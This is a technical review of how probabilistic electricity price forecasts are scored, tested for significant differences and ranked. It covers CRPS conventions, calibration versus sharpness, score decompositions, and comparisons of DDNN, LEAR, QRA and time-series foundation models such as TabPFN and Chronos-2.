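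A forecaster in this position has a reason to report a wider distribution than the one fitted to past data, and how much wider depends on the score. Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging, and show that it is generally possible when the spread may change after the model has been fitted. This is consistent with the definition of propriety, because the forecaster's full belief is an equal mixture of the two normal distributions, and reporting that mixture would give a better expected score than any single normal distribution. But few forecasting models include the chance that the market will change, so their unadjusted output may not be the best report, even under a proper score.

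### Reading a published CRPS

Some electricity price studies report CRPS values that are half the true value because they average the pinball loss over the 99 percentiles without multiplying by two. Lipiecki and Weron identify three such studies, including the 2023 paper by Marcjasz and colleagues that proposed the DDNN. The mistake doesn't affect rankings within a study, but a reader who compared a study that makes it with one that doesn't could conclude that one model was twice as good as another when they were equal.

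The ratio of the CRPS to the MAE is a rough check on whether a published CRPS includes the factor of two. For a correct normal forecast, the ratio is about 71%. In Lipiecki and Weron's results, which use the full CRPS, it is between 72% and 77% for all eleven models in all three countries. A published ratio of about 36% is therefore a strong sign that the factor is missing.

The number of quantiles also affects the score. Twice the average pinball loss approaches the CRPS only if the levels are close together and extend far into the tails. For the correct forecaster in the table, whose true CRPS is 5.64, the 99 percentiles give about 5.70, which is 1% too high. The nine deciles give 6.17, which is 9% too high, because they leave out the outer levels, where the expected pinball loss is smallest. Comparing one model's score on deciles with another's on percentiles would therefore put the model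 scored on deciles at a disadvantage.

A coarse grid also leaves part of the forecast unscored. If the highest level is 0.9, two forecasters with the same deciles get the same score even if one expects occasional prices of 500 EUR/MWh and the other rules out anything above 150. Among foundation models, Chronos-2 produces quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99, but Google's TimesFM-2.5 produces only the nine deciles. In Lipiecki and Weron's battery-trading test, one strategy uses the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles and another uses the 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles. Only TimesFM has identical profits under both strategies in all three countries, probably because its 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles replaced the missing outer ones. If the CRPS calculation used the same substitution, TimesFM's score partly reflects that substitution and not just the model.

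Many studies express a score as a percentage improvement over a benchmark. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, because the benchmark's score also depends on the outcomes. They cite Murphy's finding that, for the Brier score, the gain from dishonest reports becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The problem is probably minor with a year or more of hourly prices.

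## Can a forecast score well and still be badly calibrated?

A sharp forecast with poor calibration can score better than a calibrated forecast that is less sharp. A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, not how two forecasts that both differ from it will rank.

### The complaint

Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026) argue in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* that this is a serious problem in practice. In their view, proper scores frequently favour sharpness over calibration, so models trained on them become overconfident. At worst, a probabilistic forecast becomes a point forecast with misleadingly narrow intervals. They want researchers to develop training methods and measures that penalise miscalibration more heavily.

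Part of their case comes from a machine-learning paper, *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020), which proves that for any set of quantile forecasts that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, there is another set with a lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration. For example, suppose the 0.9 quantile is 100 EUR/MWh on each of ten days, and nine prices are below 100 and one is 140. Calibration is perfect, and the high price contributes a pinball loss of 0.9 × 40 = 36. Raising the quantile to 150 on that day alone cuts the loss to 0.1 × 10 = 1, but calibration is worse because all ten prices are now below their 0.9 quantiles.

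This trick requires knowing in advance which day will have the high price, so no forecaster could use it in a rolling test. The proof describes a danger in training, when a flexible model can shift its quantiles towards the prices it is fitted to.

The experiments in the same paper are better evidence for the complaint, because they use new data. Chung and colleagues predicted ten properties of the plasma in a fusion reactor. A neural network trained on the pinball loss had the lowest pinball loss and the sharpest forecasts on all ten, but the best calibration on only one. On the other nine, its pinball loss was about 1% to 11% lower than the best-calibrated method's.

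However, the interval score, which is also proper, gave a different ranking. A network trained on it had the best interval score on all ten properties, and on eight it was better calibrated than the network trained on the pinball loss. The interval score penalises misses more heavily at higher nominal levels, so averaging it over many levels weights the tails much more heavily than the pinball loss does.

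Chung and colleagues also recalibrated the interval-score network on eight standard regression datasets, using data held out from training. Average calibration improved on all eight, and the pinball loss rose on none, although the intervals became wider on six. On the Boston house-price dataset, the intervals became 52% wider and the loss fell by 19%. These results suggest that the pinball loss does not simply favour narrow intervals.

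### The electricity experiment

Lettner and colleagues tested the idea on hourly European day-ahead prices. Their first model has two stages. A neural network called NHITS uses the previous 168 hours to forecast the next 24, and randomly switching off parts of the network on each run produces different point forecasts. QRA then predicts quantiles from these forecasts and calendar variables.

They trained the second stage in three ways. The first used the ordinary pinball loss. The second used a loss from Chung and colleagues that raises a quantile if too few prices fall below it, lowers it if too many do, and penalizes excessive width. The third used the same loss but alternated ordinary training batches with batches grouped by weekday and hour, to encourage calibration within each group.

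Their second model is a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one. They trained it on the logarithmic score, the CRPS and the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several prices at once.

The expected calibration error (ECE) in the table is the average absolute gap between a quantile level and the share of prices at or below that quantile.

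| Model | Training loss | CRPS | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS with QRA | Pinball | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| NHITS with QRA | Calibration loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| NHITS with QRA | Calibration loss, grouped batches | 21.74 | 0.274 |
| Normalising flow | Logarithmic score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalising flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalising flow | Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

All six sets of forecasts are poorly calibrated. A normal forecast with the right mean and half the right standard deviation would have an ECE of about 0.10, and none of the six does better. Training on a proper score did not guarantee calibration.

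But for both types of model, the training loss that gave the lowest CRPS also gave the lowest ECE, so the results do not show that the CRPS favoured miscalibrated forecasts. Training the normalising flow on the CRPS instead of the logarithmic score cut its CRPS by 21% and its ECE by about a third.

The CRPS and calibration clearly conflict only when the two types of model are compared. QRA with the calibration loss has a 13% lower CRPS than the normalising flow trained on the CRPS, but nearly twice the ECE. It therefore scores better despite being much worse calibrated, even though its loss was designed to improve calibration.

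Overconfidence alone cannot explain the errors of the calibration-loss models. If half of all prices fall below the median forecasts and the quantiles do not cross, the ECE over evenly spaced levels cannot exceed about 0.25, the value for a forecaster who gives the correct median at every quantile level. An ECE of 0.27 therefore suggests that the whole distribution was often too high or too low. Lettner and colleagues report that the PIT histograms of both types of model showed bias or overconfidence.

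They suggest that the calibration loss may have failed because electricity prices are dependent over time and change with the seasons, unlike the data in standard regression tests. But they changed the model as well as the loss. The pinball version fits a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile, while the calibration version uses one neural network per hour for all quantiles. They also gave calibration and sharpness equal weight, whereas Chung and colleagues tuned the balance for each dataset. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the calibration loss itself.

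### Splitting the CRPS into three parts

To find out why one forecast scores better than another, a researcher can split the mean CRPS into parts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, start from three sets of forecasts for the same test period:

1. The original forecasts.
2. Recalibrated forecasts, which replace each original with the distribution of outcomes that followed forecasts like it.
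3. A reference forecast, which gives the distribution of all outcomes in the test period every time.

Miscalibration is the mean CRPS of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones. Discrimination is the mean CRPS of the reference minus that of the recalibrated forecasts, so it measures how well the forecasts separate one situation from another. Uncertainty is the mean CRPS of the reference. It follows that:

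Mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the same for every forecaster tested on the same prices. A forecaster can therefore make up for worse miscalibration with better discrimination.

For example, suppose prices over a long period are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 EUR/MWh. Given one forecaster's information, each day's price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12.5, and the forecaster reports that distribution. A second forecaster has a better wind forecast, which reduces the standard deviation to 10, but this forecaster reports 5. Both report the right mean given what they know. The CRPS of a correct normal forecast is its standard deviation divided by √π, which gives most of the figures below.

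| | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 59% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.46 |
| Discrimination | 15.52 | 16.93 |
| Uncertainty | 22.57 | 22.57 |
| Mean CRPS | 7.05 | 6.10 |

Miscalibration raises the overconfident forecaster's CRPS by 0.46, but the better wind forecast lowers it by 1.41, so the total is 13% lower than the calibrated forecaster's. Even if the overconfident forecaster reported a standard deviation of 2, so that its 90% intervals covered only 26% of prices, it would still score slightly better than the calibrated one.

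The overconfident forecaster is worth keeping because doubling the width of its distributions would remove the miscalibration and lower its CRPS to 5.64. The calibrated forecaster cannot make a similar improvement without better information. The German DDNN ensemble of Brusaferri and colleagues fits this pattern. Even before a conformal adjustment corrected its coverage, it had a better interval score than a rival with more accurate coverage.

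The same example also limits the complaint about proper scores, because correcting miscalibration always improves the expected CRPS when the forecaster's information stays the same. A miscalibrated forecast can beat only a forecast that discriminates less well or is also miscalibrated. If both are miscalibrated, the lower-ranked forecast may simply be too wide, which the CRPS penalises more than being too narrow. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) treats accuracy as a combination of calibration and resolution for all types of forecast, and presents the advice to maximise sharpness subject to calibration as a special case.

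### Measuring the parts

The hard step with real data is deciding which forecasts are alike. Candille and Talagrand proposed in 2005 to recalibrate each distinct forecast separately. But electricity forecasts almost never repeat exactly, so each recalibrated forecast would put all its probability on the one price that followed. Its CRPS would be zero, so the method would attribute the entire original score to miscalibration.

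Hersbach's method, published in 2000 for sets of simulated outcomes, remains popular. It measures miscalibration much as a rank histogram does, by comparing how often outcomes fall below each simulated value with how often they should. It gives more weight to wider gaps between the values. The method calculates discrimination as the remainder, which can be negative.

Hersbach's method pools all forecasts, so opposite errors can cancel. In an example that Arnold and colleagues take from Candille and Talagrand, rescaled here to prices, a forecaster gives a uniform distribution from 0 to 100 EUR/MWh on half the days and from 100 to 200 on the rest. Prices are in fact concentrated towards 0 on the first kind of day and towards 200 on the second. The PIT histogram for all days together is flat, and Hersbach's method detects no miscalibration, but the true miscalibration is 3.3 EUR/MWh, a fifth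 of the mean CRPS of 16.7.

Arnold and colleagues propose recalibrating all forecasts together by finding the distributions with the lowest mean CRPS that preserve the forecasts' order. If one forecast is at least as high as another at every quantile level, its recalibrated version must also be at least as high as the other's. None of the three parts can then be negative.

Estimates of miscalibration depend heavily on the method used. For one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts at Frankfurt Airport, the mean CRPS was 0.75 millimetres. Miscalibration accounted for 0.08 of this under a slightly modified version of Hersbach's method and 0.34 under the method of Arnold and colleagues. Discrimination was 0.54 under the first method and 0.80 under the second. A miscalibration figure is therefore of little use unless the method is named, and figures from different methods are not comparable.

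The newer method can overstate miscalibration. It relies on ordering the forecasts, but two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither is higher at every level. If few forecasts can be ordered, the recalibrated ones move too close to the observed prices, and miscalibration looks too large. Arnold and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring crossings outside a range that contains all the outcomes, but electricity models whose spread changes a lot from day to day may still produce many crossings inside it. The recalibration also uses the test prices, so even a perfect forecaster would usually have some measured miscalibration in a finite sample.

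### A conflict in German prices

Calibration and the CRPS give conflicting results for Weron and Maciejowska's 95% intervals for German prices from 2022 to 2024. The earlier figures for historical simulation and quantile regression came from versions that average forecasts from four estimation windows, while the table below gives the single-window versions. The table's tail score averages the same pinball losses as the CRPS, but over only the ten lowest and ten highest of the 99 percentiles (0.01 to 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.99).

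| Method | Coverage | Hours passed | CRPS | Tail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 94.45% | 23 of 24 (95.83%) | 17.80 | 8.10 |
| Quantile regression | 93.43% | 11 of 24 (45.83%) | 17.22 | 7.69 |
| Multiple split | 95.43% | 22 of 24 (91.67%) | 18.31 | 7.99 |

Multiple split repeatedly divides the past year at random into days for fitting the model and days for collecting its errors, then pools the resulting forecasts. Of the three methods, it has the coverage closest to 95% but the worst CRPS. Quantile regression has the best CRPS but fails the coverage test in more than half of the hours.

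The failures reflect a shortfall in coverage that is small on average. With 1,096 days, an hour passes at the 5% level if 42 to 69 prices fall outside their intervals, which means coverage of 93.7% to 96.2%. Quantile regression's average coverage is just below that range. If a normal forecast with the right mean had 95% intervals that covered 93.4% of prices, its standard deviation would be about 6% too small, and its expected CRPS would be only 0.1% higher than the best possible. Quantile regression's CRPS is 3.3% lower than historical simulation's, so a small advantage elsewhere in the distribution could easily outweigh the shortfall in coverage.

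The advantage probably comes from intervals that respond to the expected price. Historical simulation adds the same 182 past errors to the point forecast whether it is 40 or 400 EUR/MWh, while quantile regression can widen its intervals when the expected price is high. This flexibility was probably valuable in a period that included the 2022 energy crisis, although Weron and Maciejowska do not split the CRPS to check.

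If that explanation is right, historical simulation may even be the less calibrated method by the decomposition's stricter standard, because intervals that are too wide at low prices and too narrow at high prices can still pass the Kupiec test.

The Spanish results are closer. Quantile regression passed the coverage test in 9 of the 24 hours and historical simulation passed in all 24, but quantile regression had a slightly lower CRPS (12.84 against 12.93). Historical simulation had the lower tail score (5.41 against 5.45). The averaged versions for Germany showed a similar reversal. Quantile regression had a lower CRPS than multiple split (16.23 against 16.42), but it had a higher tail score (7.40 against 7.00) and passed in half as many hours. In both cases, a proper score that concentrates on the tails ranked the two methods in the same order as the coverage test, while the full CRPS ranked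 them in the opposite order.

### What to report

A study that ranks forecasters by CRPS should also report their coverage at several nominal levels or show a reliability diagram. The size of any shortfall in coverage matters as much as the result of a calibration test, because with enough data the test will reject even forecasts with trivial errors. A tail score is also useful if the forecasts are meant for managing risk.

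The ECE cannot replace the CRPS in this role, because in a stable market a climatological forecaster would have an ECE close to zero but no discrimination. Chung and colleagues tune their calibration loss by checking calibration in many subgroups of the data, since a model trained only for average calibration could end up producing this kind of forecast.

When the method with the best CRPS is not the best calibrated, it would help to recalibrate every method in the same way, using only prices known when each forecast was made, and then score the forecasts again. If the sharper method still scores better, its lead does not depend on its rivals' uncorrected calibration errors. If it does not, the original ranking partly reflected which methods had already been adjusted. Researchers who compare training losses should likewise keep the model the same, as Lettner and colleagues did for the normalising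 flow but not for QRA.

Users who cannot recalibrate a forecast need a stricter rule. It makes sense for the retailer who sets aside cash to cover the 0.95 quantile to first require acceptable calibration at that level, including in winter, and then compare scores only among the forecasts that qualify.

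## Which forecasters have scored best, and how firm are the rankings?

A forecaster with a lower average score than a rival may be better or just lucky. In Lipiecki and Weron's German tests, the DDNN had a CRPS of 10.70 EUR/MWh over five years and Chronos-2 had 11.80. To judge whether the DDNN is better, a researcher needs to know how much that gap would vary across other five-year periods with similar prices.

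### Testing a difference in scores

The most common test is one that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. It uses the difference between two forecasters' losses on the same day, so a day that is equally hard for both has no effect. Let d be forecaster A's loss minus forecaster B's, and let d̄ be its average over T days. The statistic is:

DM = d̄ / √(V/T)

If the days are independent, V is the variance of d. If the two forecasters have the same expected loss, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

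Suppose A's CRPS is 0.5 EUR/MWh lower than B's on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 6 EUR/MWh. The DM statistic is then about −1.6 over one year, which is not significant, and −3.6 over five years. If 0.5 is the true difference, a one-year test will detect it only about 36% of the time, and a five-year test about 95% of the time.

The days are often not independent. One model may cope better than another with a gas crisis and stay ahead for weeks. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, therefore use the Newey-West estimate of V:

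V = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(m + 1)) γⱼ, summed over j from 1 to m

Here γ₀ is the variance of d and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart. Suppose the correlation between differences j days apart is 0.3ʲ. If two forecasters are equally good, a test that doesn't account for this correlation will show a significant difference about 15% of the time instead of 5%. With m = 4, the value that Lettner and colleagues' rule gives for a year of data, the rate falls to roughly 7%.

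*A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) leaves out the covariances because every forecast is only one day ahead. An ideal forecaster's errors would be unpredictable from one day to the next, but the gap in scores between two imperfect forecasters may still be predictable.

Ciarreta and colleagues also point out that the test rejects too often in short samples. The researcher has to estimate V from the same few days, and when the estimate is too low, DM is too large. With 30 independent days, two equally good forecasters would differ "significantly" just over 6% of the time, and correlated days make the problem worse. The standard correction multiplies DM by √((T − 1)/T) and compares the result with Student's t distribution instead of the normal. (Ciarreta and colleagues print T + 1 instead of T − 1, which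 would make the statistic larger.) The correction is negligible for a year of data, and it can't correct for a test month that was unlike the rest of the year.

### One auction, one loss

Each daily auction sets 24 hourly prices, so a year has 8,760 prices but only 365 auctions. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the DDNN, adds up the CRPS of the 24 hours and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the daily totals. If the loss differences in any two hours of a day have a correlation of 0.5, treating the hours as independent makes the standard error about 3.5 times too small. A test at the 5% level would then find a significant difference between two equally good forecasters 58% of the time.

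The daily total hides differences between hours. Ciarreta and colleagues test each hour separately and find that the ranking of their models changes considerably over the day.

Many recent studies use a test of conditional predictive ability, which Giacomini and White published in 2006. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024), in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, write it as a regression:

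Δ_d = φ′X_{d−1} + ε_d

Δ_d is the difference between the two forecasters' total losses on day d. X_{d−1} contains a constant and earlier values of Δ, all of which were known the day before. The null hypothesis is that every coefficient in φ is zero, so that the forecasters are equally good on average and nothing in X predicts which of them will do better tomorrow. To test it, the researcher multiplies each day's Δ_d by X_{d−1} to get a vector z_d and calculates:

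GW = T × z̄′ Ω⁻¹ z̄

Here z̄ is the average of z_d, and Ω is the average of z_d z_d′. With a constant and one earlier difference, GW approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 5.99. With the constant alone, GW is close to the square of a DM statistic that ignores the covariances.

For example, suppose forecaster A is better by 1 EUR/MWh in calm weeks, B is better by 1 EUR/MWh in volatile weeks, and calm and volatile weeks are equally common. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test would usually find no significant difference. The Giacomini-White test would reject equal conditional predictive ability, because the forecaster that did better yesterday will probably do better again today, and a trader could use this pattern to switch between them. A rejection therefore doesn't by itself show that one forecaster has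 the lower average loss, and the sign of the average difference still matters.

### Twelve days in 2014

The ranking from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014) rests on very little data. *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the competition attracted 581 participants from 61 countries to its load, price, wind and solar tracks. *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices* (Weron, 2015) describes the price track, in which 287 contestants submitted 99 quantiles for each of the 24 hours of the next day. The organisers scored the quantiles with the pinball loss.

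*Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2015) lists a team from the French utility EDF and one from Wrocław University of Technology at the top of the price track. Weron credits quantile regression averaging (QRA) with second place and, in brackets, with first. The Polish team certainly used QRA. *A hybrid model for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electricity price forecasting* (Maciejowska and Nowotarski, 2016) describes a model that combines point forecasts, pre-filtering, quantile regression on the forecasts, and post-processing. The EDF team's method was at least closely related to QRA. *Probabilistic load and price forecasting* (Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec, 2015) presents quantile regression with smooth curves for the inputs, along with combinations of several "expert" forecasts.

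*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) reproduces the leading entrants' results for each task, as improvements over the organisers' benchmark. Each of the 12 scored tasks covered a single day. The EDF team had an overall rating of 71.7% and the Polish team 67.7%. Averaging the task results with weights that rise steadily from 1 for the first day to 12 for the last gives both figures.

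The EDF team did better on seven of the 12 days and the Polish team on five. Many entrants did worse than the benchmark on the tenth day, when the EDF team's loss was 4% higher than the benchmark's and the Polish team's was 42% higher. Without that day, the Polish team would have led the EDF team by 83.9% to 82.8%. All five winning teams had ratings above 64%, so there is little doubt that they were much better than the benchmark, but their order is less certain.

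### The DDNN and a better benchmark

Marcjasz and colleagues tested forecasts over a much longer period, 554 days of German prices from June 2019 to the end of 2020. They compared the DDNN with two point forecasters, LEAR and an ordinary neural network, and used quantile regression to turn the point forecasts into distributions. They report half the CRPS, so I have doubled their figures here. The best DDNN scored 2.60 EUR/MWh, compared with 2.80 for the ordinary network with QRA and 3.15 for LEAR with QRA. The DDNN's lead over every rival was significant in the Diebold-Mariano test.

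That DDNN was an average of four networks, each with settings (such as the number of neurons and the learning rate) chosen in a separate search. The four sets performed within 2% of each other on the data used to choose them, but their scores on new data differed by up to 10%. Individual networks also did worse than the ordinary network with quantile regression, so the DDNN's first place depended on the averaging. The DDNN's 90% intervals passed the Kupiec test in 13 of the 24 hours, compared with 23 for a naive forecast whose CRPS was nearly three times as high.

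Lipiecki and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 554 days, with these results for the CRPS (again doubled):

| | LEAR with quantile regression | DDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 3.32 | 2.61 |
| Repeat | 2.70 | 2.68 |

The DDNN's lead shrank from 22% to less than 1%, almost entirely because LEAR improved. Lipiecki and colleagues transformed the prices to reduce the effect of spikes and estimated the regression with a slower but more accurate method. The DDNN's score got slightly worse, although they used the original code and settings. They attribute this mainly to the archived load and renewable forecasts for 2015 to 2017, which no longer matched those in the original study. The renewable forecasts typically differed by about 3%, and by at most about 45%.

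They then extended the test to the end of 2023 and added Spain. They converted LEAR's point forecasts into distributions in three ways: quantile regression, conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression. The isotonic method assumes only that every quantile of the price rises with the point forecast, and estimates the rest of the distribution's shape from past prices. The table compares the average of the three distributions with the DDNN.

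| Test period | Germany: LEAR average | Germany: DDNN | Spain: LEAR average | Spain: DDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to 2020 | 2.62 | 2.68 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| 2021 | 7.94 | 10.79 | 7.66 | 9.25 |
| 2022 | 20.40 | 26.75 | 13.97 | 16.60 |
| 2023 | 8.43 | 10.53 | 8.74 | 8.76 |

Over the whole period, the average significantly outperformed the DDNN in the Giacomini-White test, as did every individual version of LEAR, including one that assumed normal errors.

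However, the DDNN was at a disadvantage because its settings came from German data for 2015 to 2018. Lipiecki and colleagues kept them through the energy crisis and used them for Spain too, because a new search would have taken weeks. With these old settings, the DDNN's German CRPS from 2021 to 2023 was 21% higher than that of LEAR with conformal prediction. In the later study by Lipiecki and Weron, which chooses new settings every year, the DDNN's CRPS was 13% lower than LEAR's from 2021 to 2025. The periods and some details of both models differ, but the new settings probably explain much of the change.

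### Fine-tuning foundation models

Fine-tuning means continuing a foundation model's training on data from the market it will forecast. Lettner and colleagues fine-tuned two such models, Salesforce's Moirai and ChronosX, on German prices up to 2022 and tested them on 2024 prices. ChronosX extends Amazon's original Chronos to accept inputs other than past prices. The main benchmark was NHITS with QRA, the two-stage model from the calibration experiment described earlier. The table gives the CRPS in EUR/MWh.

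| Model | Parameters | German prices and calendar | Best result with extra inputs | Pretrained on 14 neighbouring zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS with QRA | 115,000 | 16.87 | 15.98 | 13.54 to 13.60 |
| ChronosX | 46 million | 13.86 | No gain in validation | 13.29 to 13.64 |
| Moirai | 91 million | 14.22 | 18.39 | 16.49 to 16.84 |

With only prices and calendar variables from one market, the fine-tuned foundation models scored clearly better. Without fine-tuning, they scored 16.25 and 16.63, only slightly better than NHITS. When NHITS was also trained on neighbouring countries' prices, it matched ChronosX with about one four-hundredth of the parameters. The foundation model's advantage may therefore have come largely from the amount of data it was trained on.

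Lettner and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they decline to name a winner when two models differ by less than about 0.5. They used the Diebold-Mariano test to choose inputs on the 2023 data but did not test the differences in 2024. They also did not include LEAR. One of their simplest benchmarks uses the prices from the same hour on the past 28 days as the predictive distribution. It scored 19.90, better than any of their normalising flows and better than the flows in the calibration experiment.

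The inputs are a more serious limitation. None of the models had the load, wind and solar forecasts for the delivery day that bidders can see before the auction. Lettner and colleagues instead used the actual values from the same hour a week earlier, which are weak predictors of wind on the delivery day. This may be why the extra inputs improved NHITS by only 5%.

### Nine foundation models over five years

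Lipiecki and Weron gave most of their models the missing forecasts, along with carbon, gas, oil and coal prices. They tested nine variants from five families of foundation models, all without fine-tuning, against LEAR and the DDNN. For most of the foundation models, the context was the latest 1,449 days. LEAR was an average of four regressions fitted to windows of between eight weeks and three years. These are the CRPS results for 2021 to 2025:

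| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 9.64 | 8.35 |
| TabPFN-2 | 9.55 | 9.90 | 8.29 |
| DDNN | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2-synth | 11.53 | 10.62 | 9.66 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Mitra with conformal prediction | 12.08 | 11.33 | 9.66 |
| LEAR with conformal prediction | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| Chronos-2-small | 12.65 | 11.00 | 10.06 |
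| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

TabPFN-3 had the lowest CRPS in all three countries. Its score was 14.5% lower than the DDNN's in Germany, 12.3% lower in Poland and 12.4% lower in Spain. Lipiecki and Weron used the Giacomini-White test to compare the foundation models with the DDNN on daily absolute errors, squared errors and CRPS, for a total of 81 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about four of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The three TabPFN models were significantly better than the DDNN at the 1% level in all 27 of their comparisons.

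Most of the gain seems to come from better-centred forecasts. TabPFN-3's MAE was 12% to 14% lower than the DDNN's, nearly the same as the reduction in CRPS. If its main advantage had been in separating calm days from uncertain ones, CRPS should have fallen by more than MAE. The comparison does not include coverage or PIT histograms, so it does not show whether TabPFN-3's distributions are also better calibrated.

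General time-series models did less well. Moirai-2's CRPS was 51% higher than the DDNN's in Germany and 22% higher in the other two countries, and TimesFM-2.5 also scored worse than the DDNN in all three. Chronos-2 was significantly better than the DDNN in Poland, by 2%, but 10% worse in Germany. Larger models did not reliably score better. TimesFM-2.5 was the largest, with 200 million parameters, while TabPFN-2 had 11 million and the DDNN 0.4 million.

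The way each model handles inputs is a likelier explanation. TabPFN-2 and TabPFN-3 receive a table with one row for each past day. Each row contains the forecasts and earlier prices known at the time, and the price that followed, so the models can infer how the price responds to wind or demand. TimesFM-2.5 first forecasts from past prices and then corrects the result with a linear regression on the other inputs. Moirai-2 can use only past prices, and it had just 364 days of them, so its last place is weak evidence of how it would compare if all the models had the same information.

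### Combining forecasts

Averages of several forecasts did well in nearly all of these studies, because the errors of the individual forecasts partly cancel. If the errors of two point forecasts have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, the error of their average has a standard deviation about 5% smaller, since √((1 + 0.8)/2) ≈ 0.95. The gain is larger when the errors are less correlated, so a mediocre forecast can be worth including if its errors differ from those of the others.

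Lipiecki and colleagues, for example, found that the isotonic method alone had the worst German CRPS of their three methods in the first period and in 2022. Yet it contributed most to the three methods' average over the whole test in both countries, by a measure that compares the score of every possible combination with and without each member. Averaging all three also scored better than averaging any pair. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) tests a neural network that does not assume a family of distributions. It reports significant gains over the DDNN and QRA in Germany only in certain periods, but makes a similar case for the network, arguing that it adds different information.

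Pan and Ezzat tested forecasts against 2025 prices from the data provider Grid Status. The best foundation model, Chronos-2, had an average pinball loss of 1.631 over the nine deciles. CING-LEAR, a version of LEAR that Ezzat helped to develop, scored 1.664. Averaging the two models' forecasts reduced the loss to 1.541, 5.5% lower than Chronos-2 alone. Pan and Ezzat chose these two models because they performed best in the same test, so the gain on new data could be smaller.

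QRA also combines forecasts, but its results depend on which forecasts are included and how much data the regression is fitted to. Weron's version for Nord Pool combined six models. In the second half of 2013, its 90% intervals averaged 6.8 EUR/MWh wide and covered 89.3% of prices, while those from a simple autoregression averaged 11.1 EUR/MWh and covered 97.5%. Kath and Ziel's QRA intervals for the same half-year covered only 80.9%.

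### Inputs and context

Inputs can matter more than the choice of model. In Pan and Ezzat's 2025 test, adding load, solar and fuel-price data cut Chronos-2's pinball loss by 13%. Without those data, it scored 1.866, much worse than CING-LEAR. On the GEFCom2014 data, a version of TabPFN had a rating of 62.8% with extra inputs. Without them its rating was −9.0%, meaning it did worse than the organisers' benchmark.

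But more inputs do not help every model. They improved TimesFM-2.5 by only 1% in the 2025 test, and they made Moirai much worse in Lettner and colleagues' experiment. Even a comparison that gives every model the same inputs favours models that can use them.

The amount of history a model receives also matters, and may explain why two studies rank TabPFN and Chronos-2 differently. Lipiecki and Weron's TabPFN models beat Chronos-2 in all three countries, but in Pan and Ezzat's 2025 test Chronos-2 beat TabPFN by 9%. TabPFN had nearly four years of history in the European tests. Pan and Ezzat limited every foundation model to the latest 2,048 hours, or about 85 days, which excludes the same season of the previous year. They also used an older version of TabPFN and a different market, so the shorter history is only one possible reason for the different result.

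### Weak rivals and leaked prices

Some of the more impressive results for foundation models come from short tests against weak baselines. Lipiecki and Weron describe a study of the Singapore market in which foundation models cut the average percentage error by up to 37.4%. The test covered about five months and compared them with generic statistical models and neural networks, not models designed for electricity prices. Hornek and colleagues tested six foundation models on five European markets in 2024 and found that none was significantly better than a simple method that splits prices into a trend and repeating daily and weekly patterns.

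Lipiecki and Weron chose much stronger rivals, but LEAR with conformal prediction was not the best available version of LEAR. In the 2024 study, averaging the distributions from the three methods gave a German CRPS for 2021 to 2023 about 7% lower than conformal prediction alone. The same improvement would reduce LEAR's German score from 12.23 to about 11.3, which is better than Chronos-2 but still well behind TabPFN-3, at 9.15.

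A foundation model can have an unfair advantage if its pretraining data include series from the test period, even if these are only related series, such as gas prices or prices in a neighbouring country. To reduce this risk, Pan and Ezzat used 2025 prices alongside the GEFCom2014 data. TOTO 1.0, another time-series model, was the best foundation model on the 2014 data. It would have finished sixth among the original contestants, but Pan and Ezzat rank it eighth because they also count two neural networks they trained themselves. On the 2025 data, it ranked below Chronos-2 and TabPFN. Either leaked data or the change of market could explain the drop.

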